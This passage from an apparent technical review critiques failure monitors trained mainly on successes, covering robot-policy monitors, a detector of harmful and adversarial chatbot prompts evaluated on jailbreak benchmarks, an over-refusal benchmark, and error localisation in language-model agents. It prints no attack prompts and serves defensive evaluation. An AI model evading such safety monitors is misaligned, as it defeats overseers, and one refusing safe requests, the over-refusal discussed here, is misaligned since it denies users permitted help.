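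*Hidden Markov Model for the detection of a degraded operating mode* (Baysse, Gégout-Petit and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to optical equipment that has to cool down before use. The company's experts consider a lengthening cooling time a sign of wear. The researchers had logbooks for 28 devices, with at most 400 start-ups each. They corrected each cooling time for the starting temperature and averaged it over 20 start-ups, then looked for a change from a flat line to a rising one. Averaging removes much of the noise but delays detection, because the slope of the average takes 20 start-ups to change completely.

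The data contained too few changes of state to estimate every setting, so the researchers relied partly on expert judgement. They estimated that a stable device has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of degrading at each start-up, but used 1 in 100 to get earlier warnings. In the table's example, such a choice brings the probability above 50% two readings sooner.

The researchers flagged a device for maintenance when its probability of degradation equalled 1 over three successive uses. This rule flagged three of the five devices whose cooling systems later failed and none of the other 23. The researchers suggest that the two missed failures may have been unrelated to gradual wear in the cooling system. But they chose the rule by comparing several on these same 28 devices, so it might do worse on new ones. Even without that problem, detecting three of five failures is compatible with a true detection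 rate anywhere from 15% to 95%, and no false alarms in 23 devices is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 12%.

Repeated readings add less evidence than they seem to if the same cause affects them all. Groß and colleagues studied this with photographs of German road signs taken as a car approached, with rain, darkness, dirt and other defects added. Taking a majority vote over the images seen so far reduced the average error rate from 7.9% to 5.6%, and the rate at the tenth image was 3.7%. If each image had an 8% chance of error and the errors were independent, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would be about 1 in 100 billion. But dirt on a sign stays there as the car gets closer, so multiplying the separate error probabilities made the estimates heavily overconfident.

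Their own wrapper instead learns error rates from features of the whole sequence, such as how many of the answers agree. Its Brier score was 0.036, compared with 0.049 for multiplication. For 66% of cases, it also put the error rate at no more than 0.72%, with a stated confidence of 99.9%. That confidence is probably too high, because the calibration images came from only 392 photographed approaches to a sign, each altered in 28 ways. The experiment also left out the check for inputs outside the intended conditions.

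### Do stranger conditions mean worse performance?

A developer without regime probabilities might try to read the level of degradation directly from an anomaly score. Abdelli, Grießer and colleagues (2022) did this for lasers in optical networks in *Degradation Prediction of Semiconductor Lasers using Conditional Variational Autoencoder*. They trained an autoencoder on the output power of healthy lasers and set two thresholds on its reconstruction error. A score up to 0.013 meant normal operation, a score between 0.013 and 0.1 meant gradual degradation, and a higher score meant sudden degradation.

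The lower threshold gave an F1 score of 95.3% for detecting degraded lasers, where F1 combines the share of degraded cases found with the share of alarms that were correct. Even a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored 85.7%, because 75% of the test samples were degraded. The autoencoder learned from healthy lasers alone, but the researchers needed failed lasers to choose both thresholds.

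Two thresholds on one score work if worse degradation always looks more abnormal. That may be a reasonable assumption for lasers that lose power slowly or suddenly, but it is not true in general, as the maze robot of Cao and colleagues shows. At each step, the robot's checkers test the assumptions behind its design. The monitor combines the new results with the previous ones, giving the new results a weight of 0.7, and a one-class detector compares the combined results with those from normal runs.

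Four one-class detectors recognised abnormal conditions in the maze with AUROCs from 0.959 to 0.968. For a real robot arm arranging blocks with a faulty vision system, AUROCs ranged from 0.893 to 0.932. These are good results for detectors trained only on normal data, but the researchers tried many settings and reported the best score, and choosing settings by AUROC requires abnormal data.

To compare conditions, they measured how often each condition violated each assumption and added up the differences from normal operation. A selection of their results shows how poorly this total predicts the harm:

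| Condition in the maze | Difference from normal | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 96 s |
| Wrong speed | 1.94 | 105 s |
| Steering bias | 2.18 | 184 s |
| Camera distortion and wrong speed | 4.15 | 168 s |
| Camera distortion | 5.45 | 191 s |
| Camera noise | 5.51 | 254 s |

Wrong speed and steering bias look about equally unusual, but wrong speed adds 9% to the time and steering bias adds 92%. Distortion combined with wrong speed looks much more unusual than steering bias but does less harm. An anomaly score can raise the alarm here, but the robot must identify the kind of anomaly to estimate its effect.

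A few abnormal samples might be enough for that. In a preliminary test, Cao and colleagues took one random sample each from runs with camera noise, wrong speed, and noise combined with steering bias. They then added camera noise halfway through a normal run. The robot's readings moved closer to the two samples that involved noise but not to the one with wrong speed. A monitor could use these distances to look up the likely delay, much as eₖ gives the error rate for a regime. The test only illustrates the idea, since Cao and colleagues reported no accuracy for naming anomalies or predicting delays.

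The fuzzy monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* groups driving images by weather, scene, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur, without needing a developer to define the groups first. It learns from labelled data whether an object detector is reliable in each group. Each group has a typical example that a person can inspect. An image's membership in a group falls as its conditions move away from that example, and unlike probabilities, the memberships don't have to sum to one.

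Training on 6,127 images produced ten groups. The monitor classed two as unreliable, including very dark images of city streets on clear nights, and the researchers excluded both from the conditions in which the car may use the detector. For the other eight, they multiplied each group's rate of dangerous misses by its share of the images and added the results to get 0.232. This calculation is the expected-error formula with long-run frequencies in place of the probabilities for one image. A developer can use the result in a safety case as a measure of the detector's reliability across its permitted conditions.

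The monitor was much worse at catching errors as they happened. The paper's abstract reports a better increase in safety than other monitors achieved, but in the results the fuzzy monitor had the lowest safety gain of the five tested, at 0.018, while one that raised alarms at random reached 0.202. It also had the lowest availability cost, 0.014 against 0.236, because it flagged only about 3% of images. When the test counted only misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car, its safety gain was zero. This is probably because weather and brightness leave out much of what makes the detector miss a particular car, so the group's average error rate does little to predict which image will go wrong.

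## How well do robot monitors trained only on successes perform?

Robots are a demanding test for monitors trained on normal data. Each movement changes what the robot sees next, so a small error can grow over hundreds of steps. An alarm is also much more useful before the robot drops something than afterwards.

The robots discussed here run on learned controllers, most of which imitate human demonstrations. The controller takes recent camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs a short plan of movements. The robot carries out the first part of the plan, then the controller makes a new one. Most controllers draw the plan at random from a learned distribution, so the same scene can lead to different plans.

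### Do successive plans agree?

If a controller plans 16 movements ahead and carries out eight before planning again, the end of the old plan covers the same moments as the start of the new one. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, use this overlap to detect erratic behaviour. A robot can reasonably pass an obstacle on either side, but it may hit the obstacle if successive plans keep switching sides.

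Their score is called STAC, for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. At each decision, STAC samples a batch of plans and measures how far their distribution is from the previous batch's over the time steps both batches cover. It sums these distances from the start of the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs. Comparing whole distributions avoids treating a robot as erratic just because two random draws differ.

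In a simulated box-closing task with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, STAC caught 99% of failures and left 93% of successful runs unflagged. Three monitors that compared image features with those of normal runs caught every failure there, but only because they flagged every run.

STAC can miss a robot that is consistently wrong. When most failures involved stalling, drifting away or consistently doing the wrong thing, it caught only 44% of them. Agia and colleagues therefore added a general-purpose vision-language model, which uses a video of the run and a description of the task to assess whether the robot is making progress. The combined monitor, Sentinel, caught 93% of these failures, with a 7% increase in the false alarm rate. The language model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable when a robot has stalled but too slow when it is about to knock something over.

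Sentinel also caught all ten failures of a physical robot pushing a chair, and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. This is encouraging for a monitor calibrated on ten successes. However, a monitor that misses a quarter of failures would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

Another weakness of a running total is that it rises as a run goes on, even if nothing is wrong. Failed runs often last until the time limit. Römer and colleagues found that totals worked much better on tasks where failed runs were much longer than successful ones, and concluded that totals separate failures from successes mainly by length. A timer could do the same. In a simulated task where a robot puts a square nut on a rod, successful runs took 151 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Xu and colleagues tested STAC on this task and found that its alarms came after 352 steps on average.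 If completion times are roughly Gaussian, a timer set to 191 steps would flag about 2% of successful runs and catch every failed run still going at that point, well before STAC's average alarm.

### FAIL-Detect

Xu and colleagues designed their own monitor, FAIL-Detect, to give faster alarms without any failure data. The developer first trains a score on the same successful demonstrations used to train the controller. The developer then has the robot do the task, keeps the successful runs, and uses their scores to set the time-varying band described earlier. The robot's own runs matter here because a robot may succeed more slowly or less smoothly than the person it imitates.

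FAIL-Detect can use many scores. One of the two best in the main simulated tests was random network distillation, which works as follows:

1. Create two neural networks with random weights and freeze one of them, the target.
2. Train the other network, the predictor, to reproduce the target's outputs on observations and actions from successful demonstrations.
3. During a run, use the squared difference between the two networks' outputs as the anomaly score.

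The target's outputs are arbitrary and serve only to give the predictor something to learn. The predictor's errors should be larger on inputs unlike those it was trained on, but as with reconstruction error, training doesn't guarantee a large error on failures.

The other leading score, logpZO, comes from a network that learns to turn observations into Gaussian noise. Training takes an observation O, a random noise vector Z and a point part of the way between them, O + s(Z − O), where s is between 0 and 1. The network f learns to predict the direction Z − O from that point and s. For a new observation, a single step gives an estimate of the matching noise, and the score is its squared length:

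Ẑ = O + f(O, 0)

score = ‖Ẑ‖²

Xu and colleagues reason that a familiar observation should lead to ordinary Gaussian noise, and an unfamiliar one to a point unusually far from the centre. But there may be a simpler explanation. If training pairs each observation with independent noise, the noise averages to zero, so the best prediction at s = 0 is f(O, 0) = −O. A perfectly trained network would then give Ẑ = 0 for every familiar observation. If so, logpZO measures the network's error on a prediction whose correct value is known, so it closely resembles random network distillation and is not really an estimate of density.

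The researchers tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, in ordinary conditions and with the camera raised by 10 cm partway through the run. With their main type of controller, they used 1,000 test runs per task in ordinary conditions and 2,000 with the moved camera. They also tested a physical two-armed robot on folding a towel and cleaning up a spill, using 20 to 50 runs in each setting.

Using whichever score did best in each setting, the average balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robot. A monitor with a balanced accuracy of 76% and a false alarm rate of 5% would miss 43% of failures. The averages are also somewhat optimistic, because a developer without failure examples could not know which score would do best. The flow-based score would have been a sensible choice, since it was among the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons in the main simulated tests,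 compared with ten for random network distillation and nine for STAC.

The physical results are much less certain than the simulated ones. In the towel task under ordinary conditions, only two of the 20 test runs failed, so missing one failure would lower the balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points.

FAIL-Detect was faster than STAC. Computing the flow-based score took 0.033 to 0.04 seconds per step, while STAC took 1.45 seconds because it sampled 256 plans each time. The researchers considered STAC too slow for the physical robot and left it out of the tests there. They also left out the vision-language model, so they did not compare FAIL-Detect with the full Sentinel monitor.

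STAC's alarms came late for a different reason, mostly its threshold. When the researchers gave STAC a time-varying band, it raised alarms in the nut task after an average of 119 steps instead of 352. The band made alarms earlier in all eight simulated settings, but improved the researchers' weighted measure of accuracy in only five.

Thresholds set on ordinary runs still worked when the simulated camera moved, but not in the physical tests with the crumpled towel. In the towel tests, recalibrating on successful runs from the changed setting helped. This requires no failure examples, but the developer has to know about the change and collect new runs before relying on the monitor.

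FAIL-Detect often raised an alarm just as something visibly went wrong, such as a nut slipping out of the gripper or a robot dropping a hammer while passing it between its arms. This suggests that the scores respond to real problems, but an alarm at that moment is too late to prevent the drop. The researchers also noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

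### Requiring two signs of trouble

Römer and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms in unfamiliar but harmless conditions. Their monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only when both the observations are unfamiliar and the robot's planned actions are uncertain.

FIPER measures unfamiliarity by applying random network distillation to the controller's internal features of the images, not to the images themselves. A change in the images that doesn't alter those features will not affect the robot's plans, so it need not raise the score.

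To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples a batch of plans and computes their entropy. For each planned moment and direction of movement, it sorts the sampled positions into bins and calculates

H = −Σ p_b log₂ p_b

where p_b is the share of samples in bin b. It then adds up the results over the plan. Variance would be a poor substitute. Suppose half the plans pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left and half pass it 10 cm to the right. The variance is 100 cm², but the entropy is only 1 bit because there are two clear options. If the plans instead spread evenly over eight bins between those positions, the variance falls to about 33 cm² while the entropy rises to 3 bits. The robot is much less sure what to do in the second case, and only the entropy reflects this.

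FIPER adds up each score over the most recent decisions, so one odd image is less likely to cause an alarm and the total does not keep growing with the length of the run. It raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their own thresholds, so the false alarm bound explained earlier still holds.

However, the combination misses a failure whenever either score does. If one score misses 10% of failures and the other misses 15%, the combination misses at least 15%, and perhaps 25% or more if the two scores rise at different times. Both scores may stay low when a robot confidently puts a familiar cup in the wrong place.

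Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two physical tasks, using 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each physical one. The table shows how much the results depend on the rule for combining scores and on the type of threshold. Alarm times are given as fractions of the time limit, averaged over the failures caught.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Average alarm time |
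|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Band for the whole run | 72% | 16% | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Both scores | Separate for each time step | 91% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Either score | Band for the whole run | 98% | 82% | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Either score | Separate for each time step | 100% | 95% | 0.53 | 0.02 |

FIPER's main results use both scores with a separate threshold for each time step, but the proof of the false alarm bound does not cover that version. The version it does cover misses 28% of failures, compared with 9% for the main version, and its false alarm rate of 16% is well above the intended rates of 1% to 10%. The tests included changed conditions, where the bound does not apply, and the researchers used the same successful runs for training and calibration, which the proof does not allow.

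FIPER still did better than the other monitors in these tests, with a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the flow-based score and 0.68 for STAC. Plan entropy alone reached 0.74, so most of FIPER's advantage came from plan entropy. Accuracy varied widely between tasks, from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing a chair. The researchers chose each method's window length and threshold type by its performance across the test tasks, which a developer without failure examples could not do.

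### What do failure examples add?

The October 2026 paper *ReAP* allows a comparison between monitors trained only on successes and monitors also trained on failures. Its monitor, also called ReAP, is trained on both. One part estimates the current risk from camera images. Another predicts how the first part will represent the scene after the robot's next movements, and estimates the risk of that future scene. Either part can raise an alarm if its estimate crosses a threshold, and both thresholds come from successful runs only.

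Training needs only the outcome of each run. In a successful run, every image has a risk label of 0. In a failed run of T steps, the label at step t is t/(T − 1), so it rises steadily from 0 to 1. With this scheme, no one has to mark when each failure began, and the harmless first moments of a failed run get low risk labels.

The researchers' main measure is a time-weighted version of balanced accuracy, because late alarms are less useful. A failure caught at step t of T counts as 1 − t/T instead of 1, so one caught halfway through counts as 0.5. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, as does one that flags every run at the first step.

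The comparison covers four robot controllers on simulated tasks. It also includes SAFE, an earlier monitor trained on the controller's internal signals from labelled successes and failures. Each cell below gives balanced accuracy, then the time-weighted measure.

| Controller | Random network distillation (successes only) | FIPER (successes only) | SAFE (with failures) | ReAP (with failures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
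| OpenVLA | 0.715 / 0.584 | 0.808 / 0.559 | 0.687 / 0.622 | 0.770 / 0.701 |
| π0 | 0.874 / 0.751 | 0.866 / 0.683 | 0.869 / 0.758 | 0.865 / 0.780 |
| π0.5 | 0.733 / 0.667 | 0.815 / 0.645 | 0.668 / 0.589 | 0.785 / 0.701 |
| Fast-WAM | 0.585 / 0.537 | 0.597 / 0.541 | 0.559 / 0.551 | 0.779 / 0.651 |

ReAP has the highest time-weighted score in all four settings. On balanced accuracy, FIPER clearly beats ReAP with OpenVLA and π0.5, all four monitors score about the same with π0, and ReAP is far ahead with Fast-WAM. ReAP's average balanced accuracy is 0.800 and FIPER's is 0.772, but without Fast-WAM, FIPER would lead by about two percentage points.

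The two monitors make different mistakes. With OpenVLA, the reported results imply that FIPER caught 68% of failures and raised false alarms in 7% of successful runs, while ReAP caught 81% and raised false alarms in 27%. The pattern reversed with π0, where FIPER caught 85% with false alarms in 12%, and ReAP caught 78% with false alarms in 5%. A single balanced accuracy figure doesn't show these differences, which could matter a great deal to anyone who has to respond to the alarms.

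ReAP's clearest advantage is that it warns earlier than FIPER. The researchers used a vision-language model to estimate when each failure began. With OpenVLA, ReAP's alarms came an average of 8% of the run's length before that point, while FIPER's came 49% after it. With π0, ReAP was 5% early and FIPER was 18% late. These averages exclude missed failures and rely on approximate starting points. Even so, FIPER's alarms with OpenVLA mostly came well after the failure had begun.

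Failure examples do not fully explain this advantage. SAFE also learned from failures, but its balanced accuracy was lower than FIPER's in three of the four settings. ReAP also uses general-purpose image features and predicts the effects of the robot's actions. When the researchers hid the planned actions from the predictor, ReAP's time-weighted score with OpenVLA fell from 0.683 to at most 0.541, even though it still learned from the same failures.

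The training labels also affected the ranking. For this comparison, the researchers retrained SAFE with ReAP's steadily rising labels, which raised its time-weighted score with OpenVLA from 0.498 to 0.622 but lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.797 to 0.687. With labels that marked every moment of a failed run as a failure, SAFE would have beaten ReAP's balanced accuracy of 0.770, but its alarms would have come much later.

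ReAP's developers ran the whole comparison and had to make other choices that could affect it. OpenVLA normally outputs one movement at a time with no randomness, so they had to construct a range of possible actions before they could test FIPER on it. For π0.5 and Fast-WAM, they chose eight tasks each based on how often the controller succeeded.

The best-performing thresholds for ReAP's image-based part measure time as a share of the run's length, which a robot usually doesn't know until the run ends. When the team measured time in steps instead, that part's balanced accuracy with OpenVLA fell from 0.744 to 0.645. A live monitor could estimate how far the run has progressed, but may not match the reported results.

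Tests on physical robots give stronger support for using failures. The researchers trained a separate monitor for each of three tasks and tested it on 40 recorded runs.

| Balanced accuracy | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking up cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-based score (successes only) | 0.650 | 0.893 | 0.632 |
| FIPER (successes only) | 0.513 | 0.759 | 0.800 |
| SAFE (with failures) | 0.688 | 0.892 | 0.681 |
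| ReAP (with failures) | 0.713 | 0.900 | 0.800 |

ReAP was best or tied for best on every task, but the best monitor trained only on successes came close on plates and matched it on cubes. No success-only monitor did well on all three tasks, and a developer without failure examples would not know which one to choose for a given task. ReAP needed only 40 training runs for the cubes and 42 for the plates, counting both successes and failures, so a small number of failures may be enough to make a monitor more dependable.

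The benefit shrinks when the robot attempts new tasks. In another test with OpenVLA, the researchers left three tasks out of training and used successful runs of those tasks only to set thresholds. ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.677, against 0.661 for random network distillation, and ReAP's results varied by 0.070 between repetitions. The monitor apparently learned little from failures on familiar tasks that applied to new ones. The robot's actions may transfer better than its camera images. *ActProbe* (2026) predicts the probability of failure from the planned actions and reports a 9.0% lead on unseen tasks in an AUROC measure of early detection.

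Failure examples can also help to explain an alarm. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* breaks a controller's internal signals into features and names those that reliably match a concept, such as "gripper near the bowl". Its alarm score is a weighted sum of these features, with weights learned from successes and failures, so a developer can see which features caused the alarm. If a gripper closes too soon, for example, this can help show whether the error was in locating the bowl or in timing the grip. In simulation with π0.5, the named features detected failures with an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the full internal signals, and produced half as many false alarms.

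### Preparing a monitor for changed conditions

A monitor that has learned from failures can still become unreliable when conditions change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make SAFE more robust to such changes. They added distracting objects to the scene or reworded the robot's instructions without changing the task, ran the robot again and recorded whether it succeeded. They used these extra runs to train the monitor and to set its threshold.

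SAFECAST trains on failures, so it does not suit developers who have none. In simulation, its training data contained 31 failures for π0 and 193 for OpenVLA. On a physical robot, the data contained 53 for π0 and 40 for a related controller, π0-FAST. The thresholds were the only part set without failures.

The researchers tested the monitors under larger changes, including new objects, clutter and different lighting. They measured performance with the F1 score for detecting failures, averaged over a wide range of thresholds.

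| Monitor | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, physical | π0-FAST, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always raises an alarm | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every setting, but on the physical π0 robot its average F1 score was still well below that of a monitor that always raises an alarm. Failures were common in that test, so constant alarms get a high F1 score. The average also includes thresholds designed to allow false alarms in up to 90% of successful runs. At a more realistic limit of 5%, the F1 score on this robot was 0.15 with SAFE and 0.24 with SAFECAST.

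The researchers also report an area under the curve, which rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for the physical π0 robot. Unlike the usual AUROC, it covers only the part of the curve that their thresholds reached. A monitor that always raises an alarm scores 0 on this measure instead of 0.5, so 0.38 does not mean that SAFECAST ranked runs worse than chance.

Developers who cannot collect more failures can still improve a monitor by using successful runs from changed conditions to set its threshold. In one version, Rajaprakash and colleagues left SAFE's training unchanged and used these runs only for the threshold. This significantly improved their area measure in all four settings, although the F1 score rose by at most 0.04.

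More variety did not always help. Combining new objects with reworded instructions gave the best F1 scores in simulation, but for π0 the area measure was 0.28, down from 0.47 with visual changes alone. A larger set of changes, including different lighting and textures, generally did worse than the original set of objects and rewordings. The researchers also warn that SAFECAST may still fail under changes unlike those it was trained on, and that it does not restore the conformal guarantee on false alarms.

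Simulation could reduce the number of physical failures that such a monitor needs. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained one on simulated runs, then set its threshold using runs of the physical robot in varied conditions. Its average F1 score on the physical robot was 0.52, slightly above the 0.48 of a monitor trained and calibrated on a smaller set of physical runs.

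## Can unsafe prompts and failing language-model agents be detected without unsafe examples?

Researchers have also tried learning from successes alone with language models. Chatbot developers have plenty of ordinary requests, but people keep inventing new kinds of harmful ones, so no collection of harmful examples is complete. Agents are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, often using tools. Their developers can easily collect successful runs, but finding the mistake in a single failed run can take an expert hours.

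### Comparing new prompts with safe ones

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) treat any prompt that differs enough from safe ones as a possible threat. Their detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections of instructions and questions for chatbots. Three text encoders (neural networks that turn a text into a list of numbers) place each prompt at a point in space, where texts with similar meanings should lie close together.

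T3 then examines the new prompt's neighbourhood. Around each safe prompt it draws a ball that just reaches the k-th nearest other safe prompt. Around the new prompt it draws a ball that just reaches the k-th nearest of the other prompts in the same test batch. These balls give four measures, whose names have little to do with the usual measures of accuracy:

- Precision is 1 if the new prompt lies inside any safe prompt's ball, and 0 otherwise.
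- Density counts how many safe prompts' balls contain the new prompt, scaled by the number of safe prompts and by k.
- Recall is the share of safe prompts that lie inside the new prompt's ball.
- Coverage is 1 if the new prompt's ball contains any safe prompt, and 0 otherwise.

With three encoders, each prompt gets 12 numbers. A one-class SVM or a mixture of Gaussian clusters, trained only on safe prompts, learns which combinations of these numbers are usual and gives new prompts an anomaly score.

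For each test, the researchers took harmful texts from a benchmark and compared them with new safe prompts from the same sources as the training data. They report what they define as the false alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of harmful texts. With the one-class SVM, this was 2.0% on OffensEval and 3.5% on Davidson, two collections of offensive or hateful social media posts. They give 75.2% and 61.7% for the best baseline, a trained safety classifier called DuoGuard. A wider selection of their results is less one-sided:

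| Harmful texts | T3 | DuoGuard | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2.0% | 75.2% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Davidson (hateful posts) | 3.5% | 61.7% | 10.7% (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17.2% | 67.4% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 17.3% | 93.3% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 58.5% | 95.5% | 36.0% (LlamaGuard) |
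| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 87.6% | 80.6% | 72.7% (PolyGuard) |
| XSTest (harmful requests) | 87.6% | 78.1% | 73.8% (Perspective API) |

Perspective API, a commercial service that scores how toxic a text is, was a better baseline than DuoGuard on both headline sets. T3 still had a large lead on OffensEval, but on Davidson T3's rate was about a third of Perspective API's, compared with an eighteenth of DuoGuard's. Other methods did better than T3 on three of the four sets of harmful requests in the table.

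It also looks as if the percentages are miss rates at a threshold that flags 5% of safe prompts, rather than false alarm rates. In a test with 1,500 safe and 600 harmful prompts, one reported rate, 22.17%, is 133 of the harmful prompts but doesn't match any whole number of safe ones. In a smaller test with 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts, the reported 4.35% is 2 of the harmful ones. Missing 2% of offensive posts would still be a good result, but a 5% false alarm rate is high for a chatbot if harmful prompts are rare.

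### Are harmful prompts always unusual?

Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts have to depart from the patterns of ordinary language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This may be true of some attacks, but a harmful request can be worded like a harmless one. Someone who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix may be a careful parent or may want to hurt somebody. If both use the same words, no detector that reads only the prompt can distinguish them.

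Some of the paper's results count against the claim. Plain Mahalanobis distance on text features had an AUROC between 0.22 and 0.27 on AdvBench, BeaverTails, XSTest and another set of harmful requests. This means that harmful requests usually looked more typical than safe ones, perhaps because they fall inside the range of safe prompts, as house numbers do within the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.96 on AdvBench, but only 0.61 on BeaverTails and 0.58 on XSTest.

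Differences in writing style may have helped T3 where it did well. The safe examples are instructions to a chatbot, while the offensive examples in OffensEval and Davidson are social media posts. A detector that only distinguished posts from instructions would score well on both sets, but it would also flag harmless posts. A fairer test would use harmful and harmless texts from the same source.

The researchers did try one such test, using pairs of chatbot replies in which people had marked the one they preferred. They treated the preferred replies as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. No method did much better than chance. The test was very hard because the two replies might differ by a single word and many of the preferred ones contained profanity. The researchers conclude that T3 depends on carefully chosen safe data and fails when safe and harmful texts overlap.

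T3 also achieved an AUROC of 0.98 in separating safe prompts from 46 harmful requests that another group had disguised as innocent ones. This is some evidence that T3 can detect harmful requests that look harmless. But the safe prompts again came from a different collection than the disguised ones, so T3 may have detected a difference in style rather than harm.

### Safe prompts that look dangerous

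The over-refusal test partly addresses the objection about style. Over-refusal means rejecting a safe request, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, because it resembles a harmful one. OR-Bench, a benchmark for this problem, contains both harmful prompts and safe prompts on sensitive subjects, so a detector can't succeed just by telling chatbot instructions from social media posts.

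T3's AUROC on OR-Bench was 0.93 with the one-class SVM and 0.91 with the Gaussian mixture. Its error rates were 25.2% and 22.2%, respectively, compared with 43.5% for DuoGuard and 14.8% for LlamaGuard, another trained safety classifier. These results suggest that T3 can detect something more relevant than the source of a text.

However, the researchers trained this version of T3 on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts. The test therefore shows how T3 handles borderline prompts after training on similar ones, but not whether the version trained on general instructions would wrongly reject them. A developer could collect similar training data without harmful examples by reviewing rejected requests and keeping the safe ones, though this takes work.

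### Scoring one prompt at a time

Two of T3's four measures, recall and coverage, depend on the other prompts in the test batch. If the batch contains thousands of hateful posts, each post's nearest neighbours are probably other hateful posts, so the ball that reaches to its k-th neighbour is small and may contain no safe prompts. If the same post is tested with 31 safe prompts instead, its ball is much larger and may contain many safe prompts, which would make the post look more normal.

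Average recall depends on batch size even when every prompt is safe. Ganguly and colleagues prove that it is then k/n, where n is the number of prompts in the batch. With k = 5, average recall is 0.05% in a batch of 10,000 but 16% in a batch of 32. A model of normal scores fitted to one batch size may therefore be wrong for another.

Recall and coverage are meaningless for a prompt that arrives alone, because there are no other test prompts to compare it with. Precision and density still work, but using only these two gave error rates of 21% to 35% on four test sets, compared with at most 1.6% using all four measures. Most of T3's advantage on these sets therefore depends on seeing many test prompts together.

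The researchers also built T3 into software that runs language models, to check text as the model writes it. This version normally waits until enough texts are ready to score together. With batches of 32, it added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. These experiments measured speed, but not how well T3 detects a rare harmful text in a small batch of safe ones, the situation a chatbot would usually face.

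### Finding the mistake in an agent's run

An agent given harmless instructions may still misread a file or invent a fact. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) presents OAT, a method that learns what successful runs look like and uses this to locate errors in failed ones. A person or an automatic check of the final answer must first establish that a run has failed, because OAT does not determine this itself.

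OAT works on a language model's internal states:

1. For each step t, average the model's internal signals over the words of that step and compress them to 64 numbers, h_t.
2. Draw a smooth curve X through these points from the start of the run to the end.
3. Use a small neural network f to update a summary z of the run as the curve moves: change in z = f(z) × change in X.
4. Reconstruct the internal state at each step from z, giving ĥ_t, and compute the anomaly score ‖h_t − ĥ_t‖².

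Training makes the reconstruction error small on successful runs. A step in a failed run gets a high score if the model's internal state differs from what the learned pattern would produce. Because z follows the run as it unfolds, OAT can allow for several ways of completing a task. A gate weakens unfamiliar changes in X, so runs from a new setting disrupt the reconstruction less.

The shape of the curve at each step also depends on later steps, and OAT measures time as a share of the run's total length. The tested version can therefore help diagnose a run after it ends, but it can't stop an agent before it does damage.

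Yeh and colleagues collected 103 successful runs of an agent that answers questions using online tools. They trained on 80% of these and used the rest to set a threshold and decide when to stop training. They also labelled the errors in 88 failed runs by hand. These runs averaged about seven steps, of which one or two contained an error that contributed to the failure.

| Method | F1 score | AUROC |
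|---|---|---|
| One random step | 0.255 | 0.529 |
| GPT-5, prompted to find the errors | 0.181 | 0.515 |
| One-class SVM | 0.411 | 0.569 |
| Isolation forest | 0.411 | 0.589 |
| OAT with a threshold from successful runs | 0.435 | 0.629 |

OAT easily beat GPT-5, but it was only slightly better than the two classical one-class detectors, which scored each step separately. Most of the advantage over GPT-5 therefore came from comparing internal states with those of successful runs, and modelling the order of the steps added little. An AUROC of 0.629 is also modest, so a developer could use the scores to decide which steps to read first but could not rely on them to find the mistake.

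The threshold was the level that 20% of steps in held-out successful runs exceeded, so an average successful run of seven steps would have one or two flagged steps. That many false alarms is acceptable when a person already knows that a run failed, but would be too many for detecting whether a run failed.

The researchers also applied OAT to 184 failed runs from Who&When, a benchmark in which teams of agents work together. OAT's AUROC for the first decisive error was 0.758, compared with 0.584 for GPT-5. That error was among the three highest-scoring steps in 45% of runs. However, the researchers had used statistics from the test runs, without using labels, to make the new internal states comparable with the old ones. OAT did worse on every measure when they estimated this adjustment from other runs.

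OAT took 7 milliseconds per run in the first test, compared with about 40 seconds for GPT-5. If the developer didn't save the internal states while the agent was running, extracting them can bring OAT's total to around a second.

Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual step may not be the cause of a failure. An agent might run an odd but harmless search, then fail because of a mistake in an ordinary-looking calculation.

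### Learning from unlabelled failed runs

Even if a mistake leads to unusual steps, the mistake itself may not be the most unusual step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Who&When run in which an agent clicks on the wrong link and lands on an irrelevant page. Its later attempts to recover look more unusual than the click, so a detector that scores each step separately may blame one of those attempts instead.

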